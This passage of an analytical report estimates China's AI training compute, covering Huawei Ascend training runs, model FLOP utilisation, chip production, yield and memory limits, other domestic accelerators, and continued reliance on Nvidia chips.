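The V4-Pro run used at least 1,000 Huawei chips, according to a Shenzhen government post cited in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). *SLAI T-Rex* gives no chip count for that run in its main text, and its stability results come from a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That model trained for 800 steps on 128 processors in eight servers, with no skipped steps or invalid numbers. A CloudMatrix server holds eight 910Cs with two dies each, so the 128 processors are probably dies on 64 chips.

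This run was short and used a small cluster. Each step contained 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so the 800 steps covered at most 0.84 billion tokens. Pangu Ultra trained on 13.2 trillion, more than 15,000 times as many.

Post-training also tests a chip's arithmetic less severely. It makes very small changes to weights that already work, so slight arithmetic errors have little time to build up. Pre-training starts from random weights and runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips, during which some chips will fail and a small persistent error can spoil the model.

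The efficiency figure transfers better than the stability result because a training step involves much the same work in both stages, though a larger cluster would lose more time to communication. There is also good evidence that the post-training worked. Li and colleagues report that V4-Pro's average score on four operations-research benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, with no broad decline on general tests.

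### China Telecom's trillion-parameter model

The most detailed evidence on pre-training outside Huawei comes from China Telecom. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of MoE models with 105 billion to 1,119 billion parameters, trained from start to finish on Ascend. The largest used 8,192 devices, as many as Pangu Ultra. About a third of the paper's authors work at Huawei, so China Telecom didn't do this alone.

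The paper claims a "high" MFU but gives no figure. It also omits the number of training tokens, the length of the runs and how often they failed, so it is much better evidence of the training's scale than of its efficiency.

The published timings do allow a rough estimate for the middle model, which has 438 billion parameters. A training step took 39.97 seconds on 4,096 devices. The model's dimensions imply about 24 billion active parameters, if its attention is built like DeepSeek-V3's. The team planned for 16,384 sequences per step. If the timed steps had that many, with 4,096 tokens in each, then

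$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 4{,}096 \times 6 \times 24 \times 10^{9}}{39.97 \times 4{,}096} \approx 59 \text{ TFLOP/s per device}$$

The same method gave 56 TFLOP/s for Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE. At a peak of 320 TFLOP/s, China Telecom's 59 TFLOP/s would be an MFU of 18% before counting attention. The estimate would double if the sequences were 8,192 tokens long, so it shows only that China Telecom's speed was probably similar to Huawei's or better.

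Liu and colleagues are more specific about numerical errors. Two kinds of chip rarely produce identical results, because they add numbers in different orders and round at different points. These differences are usually harmless. To distinguish them from real faults, the team checks each operation against a more precise calculation on an ordinary processor, and allows a larger error when the operation adds up more numbers.

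Before one large MoE run on thousands of devices, the team found that the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, differed between two hardware platforms by too much to be explained by rounding. The first loss value matched, so the forward pass was correct, but the results diverged after the backward pass. The team compared intermediate values and traced the fault to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The training software on the two platforms applied it differently. After the team fixed this, the loss curves matched.

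The fault was therefore in the software. A small error in weight decay doesn't crash a training run, so a developer without a second platform for comparison might have trained for weeks before noticing that the model was learning badly.

Dividing a model among chips can introduce similar errors. For example, a program may fail to combine the gradients from different devices, or give tokens the wrong positions when it splits a long text. The team checks for these errors on a small cluster whenever it changes how it divides the model.

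The cluster itself also caused problems. To save power, an Ascend chip lowers its clock speed when it runs many very short operations in a row. MoE training has many such operations around the token exchange, so the chips slowed down during training. Changing the firmware threshold that triggers the slowdown increased throughput by 25% to 30% on 4,096 devices. Customers would have found this hard to fix without Huawei's help.

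Background programs also competed with the training software for the servers' CPUs. Separating the two improved throughput by 1% to 2% in small experiments and by 10% to 15% in large ones. Because problems like this grow with the cluster, a smooth run on 64 chips is weak evidence that a run on thousands will go well. DeepSeek could have had similar problems in 2025, though nobody has reported that it did.

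### The claim about GLM-5

Many websites state that the Chinese company Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips, but the model's technical report doesn't support this claim. Such a training run would be by far the largest known on Chinese hardware.

*GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, describes a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The introduction describes it as "full-stack adapted" to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend, which may have started the confusion over which chips trained the model. The chapter on these chips is about inference, and explains how the team compressed the weights to fit the model on a single Ascend server and sped up the programs that generate text. The description of the pre-training system does not name any chip.

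Some details point to Nvidia. During reinforcement learning, a post-training stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards, the team tried several programs for selecting tokens in sparse attention. One used CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which Ascend chips can't run, so at least part of the post-training work seems to have been done on other hardware. Li and colleagues also list GLM-5 among models whose post-training relied on systems built for CUDA or Google's TPU chips, although they worked with Huawei and had good reason to mention an earlier success on Ascend.

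The figure of 100,000 chips is also odd. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training GLM-5 took about 6.8×10²⁴ FLOP. With a peak of 320 TFLOP/s per chip and an MFU of 30%, 100,000 chips would deliver 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish in about eight days. Such a run is physically possible, but it would use a cluster about twelve times the size of Pangu Ultra's for little more than a week. On 8,192 chips at the same efficiency, the training would take about 100 days.

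## From chips produced to usable training compute

The GLM-5 calculation assumed that all 100,000 chips train one model and never stop. In practice, usable training compute is the product of four factors:

$$\text{usable compute} = \text{chips available for training} \times \text{peak throughput} \times \text{MFU} \times \text{productive time}$$

Productive time is the share of a run's calendar time spent on training that the developer keeps, after crashes, restarts and lost steps.

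The published Ascend runs are most informative about MFU, which was 30% for Huawei's largest MoE model and 34% in the Shenzhen post-training run. They also show that Huawei and China Telecom can each use 8,192 chips to train one model. They don't show how many chips China could spare for training, and they reveal little about productive time.

### 100,000 chips of each kind

Suppose one developer has 100,000 Ascend 910Cs running at 30% MFU and another has 100,000 Nvidia H100s at 40%. The chips peak at about 780 and 989 TFLOP/s respectively, so the Ascend cluster delivers 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP per second, 59% of the Nvidia cluster's 4.0×10¹⁹. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times the size of Pangu Ultra's, would take 49 days on the Ascend cluster and 29 on the Nvidia cluster.

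| MFU, Ascend and H100 | Productive time, Ascend and H100 | Ascend output relative to H100 | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP, Ascend and H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 100% and 100% | 59% | 49 and 29 |
| 40% and 40% | 100% and 100% | 79% | 37 and 29 |
| 30% and 40% | 70% and 90% | 46% | 71 and 33 |
| 40% and 40% | 70% and 90% | 61% | 53 and 33 |

The productive times of 70% and 90% are illustrative, but a difference that large would cancel nearly all the benefit of equal MFU. The MFU comparison also slightly understates Ascend's relative efficiency, because the 30% comes from an MoE model, while 40% is typical of dense models on Nvidia chips. The Ascend cluster would deliver 64% as much usable compute if the comparison instead used 37%, Nvidia's best MoE result on the H100.

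To match the H100 cluster in the first row, a developer would need about 169,000 910Cs, or 440 CloudMatrix 384 systems. Each system contains 6,912 optical transceivers, according to Patel and colleagues, so the cluster would have about three million, along with more chips than the H100 cluster. Any of these parts can fail, which is a reason to expect lower productive time on Ascend, though good software can work around many faults.

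Cluster size affects training time more than anything in the table. The same run would take about 600 days on 8,192 910Cs at 30% MFU.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Published estimates of Ascend production have roughly doubled since mid-2025. Blablová and Rahman cited reports of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs made in 2024 and a target of 400,000 Ascends for 2025. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship that many in 2026.

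An earlier Bloomberg report gave a similar number for 2026, up to 1.6 million, but it counted dies. The figure also included dies Huawei already had in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Since the 910C and the 950 each have two compute dies, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of these chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* puts the planned number of 910Cs at about 600,000. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about three million dies, so either Huawei has expanded its plans or one of the estimates is far off.

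Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak throughput. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei and the bottom of its interval for Nvidia.

Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, and its memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is half that of the 910C. Training operations limited by memory bandwidth would run slowly on it. The 950PRs account for about 380,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. The remaining 500,000 or so H100e come from 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs, a version of the 950 with faster memory.

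### Limits set by yield and memory

A chip factory's yield is the share of its dies that work. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, has reported yields below 50% at this level of technology, while its Taiwanese rival TSMC reaches 90%, according to Blablová and Rahman. Large dies suffer most, because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly and a die of area A₀ has yield Y₀, then a die of area A has yield

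$$Y = Y_0^{A/A_0}$$

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those chips worked, the yield of an 800 mm² die would be 12%. Under the same assumption, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's 665 mm² dies and 35% for the 950's dies, which are about 400 mm². This probably explains why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. Actual yields may be higher, since Huawei can sell a die with some faulty cores as a slower version.

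Poor yields at SMIC have limited Huawei less than they might have, because most Ascend chips so far contain dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained 2.9 million of these dies despite US sanctions by buying wafers through another company, Sophgo. That was enough for about 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. As this stock runs out, Huawei depends more on SMIC.

SMIC should have enough capacity to make Huawei's Ascend chips, but production is slow. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and its baseline forecast is that Ascend production will need at most 20,000 a month. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI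 chip revenue this year*.

The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory dies placed next to the processor. Huawei stockpiled about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in volume. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. The 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory.

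Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make about one million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggled memory would raise this total by an unknown amount. Epoch AI infers the amount smuggled from unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips and calls the result highly speculative.

Reports from 2026 support the view that memory is scarce. A person familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that shortages of memory and other parts would limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026 (Сизов, 2026, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*). At an event in September, Huawei admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also announced there that it had brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months.

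### Whether chips or efficiency matter more

For China as a whole, the number of chips matters more than MFU. Raising MFU from 30% to 40% would increase usable compute by a third, and even reaching 100% would only multiply it by 3.3, while Nvidia's 2026 output is about 25 times Huawei's.

However, the speed of each chip is becoming more important. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute in total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times. China would have far more memory than in 2026, but Huawei would still produce about a hundredth as much compute as Nvidia.

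For a single developer, efficiency can matter more, because the developer can improve its software even when no more chips are available. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its MFU, which increased its usable compute as much as nearly tripling its number of chips would have.

Usable training compute also depends on how the chips are divided among developers. Running together at 30% MFU, Huawei's 2026 output of 910Cs and 950DTs could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. But dozens of Chinese developers compete for Ascends, and many of the chips go to inference. Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that Huawei's disclosed runs used several thousand chips, while frontier training used hundreds of thousands. If the chips were concentrated in large clusters at a few developers, those developers could train much bigger models without any increase in China's total chip supply.

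### Other Chinese accelerators

Huawei makes more than three quarters of China's domestic AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate by Aqib Zakaria, gives these totals for some of the other makers:

| Maker | Chips shipped | H100e | Days to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 | 1.6 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 | 2.6 |
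| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 | 4.4 |
| Baidu Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 | 4.5 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 | 19 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 31 |

The last column is a rough upper limit on speed. It divides the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 hours that DeepSeek reported using to train V3 by each maker's H100e. This assumes that all of a maker's chips work together as efficiently as H800s, but the chips belong to many customers. The Moore Threads count is from about mid-2025, so the company may have shipped many more since.

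The table shows that several makers have shipped enough hardware for a large training run, but not what MFU their chips reach, how well they work in large clusters or how much of their 8-bit speed they keep in the 16-bit formats common in training. The conversion uses the 8-bit speed.

Announcements that a Chinese chip "supports" a model are weak evidence about training. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, contains two such claims, both about running finished models. It reports that SenseTime launched its SenseNova Loop-9B model with support from more than ten Chinese chipmakers. It also quotes a Biren employee as saying that the company's new BR20X chip matches Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and has run several language models well in customer trials.

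Inference is easier than training to move to a new chip. Inference software only has to run the forward pass, while training software also has to run the backward pass and the optimizer. A developer can serve a model from many separate groups of chips, so when a server crashes, the other groups keep running. In training, all the chips have to exchange gradients at every step, so one failed or slow chip can hold up thousands.

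These makers also compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for memory. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. More SMIC capacity for Cambricon may leave less for Huawei, so adding the two companies' targets could overstate their combined output.

### How much Chinese training still runs on Nvidia

Zakaria's estimate for all the compute available to China is 2.8 million H100e:

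| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely, mostly abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Foreign chips make up about two thirds of the total and half of what is in China. Nearly all the foreign chips in the first two rows are from Nvidia. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million H100e.

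A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about two million H100e inside China, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million, which excludes remote access.

Rented compute is the least certain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies could access between 670,000 and 9 million H100e through the cloud. The data centres' distance from China matters little for large training runs, because the chips in a run mostly communicate with each other. A reader made this point under the article in response to Zakaria, who doubts that Chinese companies can use much of the compute for such runs because of the communication delay. Rules against sending Chinese user data abroad may be a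 bigger obstacle.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino tried to check the total by estimating demand, and also got 2.8 million H100e. But his estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million and at 30% it would be 1.9 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that the total is right.

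Corvino's estimate for training is more useful here. He starts from DeepSeek-V3's reported training time, adds 50% for likely underreporting, and guesses how many runs and experiments other developers carry out. His total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, about four times what the H100 cluster in the worked example needs for 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips train for four months a year and are in use 80% of that time, China needs a training pool of about 128,000 H100e, less than 5% of its total.

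That pool could consist almost entirely of Nvidia chips. By Zakaria's count, Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000 H800s, each equal to one H100e, before the US banned them in October 2023. Corvino writes that developers reserve their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, for training. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and Nvidia chips for training.

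DeepSeek has done the same. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company and its parent had about 50,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips, including 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for training.

### Whether domestic chips add to training capacity

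One view is that counts of domestic chips overstate how much training China can do. Epoch AI expects Ascend's real performance to fall further below Nvidia's than the H100e figures suggest, because Huawei's CANN software is much less mature. Blablová and Rahman write that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their training code. Huawei can't send engineers to every customer. DeepSeek's reported failure on Ascend fits this view.

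Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis are more optimistic. In October 2026 they called Huawei's software ecosystem mature, after DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its core programs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. Chu reports that in December DeepSeek also published the inference software that runs its V4.1-Flash model for large numbers of users on Ascend 950s.

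Even if Ascend chips remain hard to train on, they could free Nvidia chips for training by taking over inference. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). These would equal about 81,000 H100e, nearly a fifth of the 431,000 that Corvino estimates China needs for inference. The order would also take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Bloomberg's sources said it could take more than a year to fill.

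How much this helps training depends on which Nvidia chips it frees. Nearly half of the foreign compute that China bought legally is in H20s, which have plenty of memory bandwidth but only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so replacing them in inference would add little to training. If developers already reserve their H800s and Blackwells for training, as Corvino believes, few good chips are left to free. Domestic chips may help more as demand for inference grows, because without them developers would have to move some of their best Nvidia chips from training to inference.

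The Inner Mongolia report also said that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DT. If the later report about V5 is right, DeepSeek has changed its mind or intends to use a different Ascend chip.
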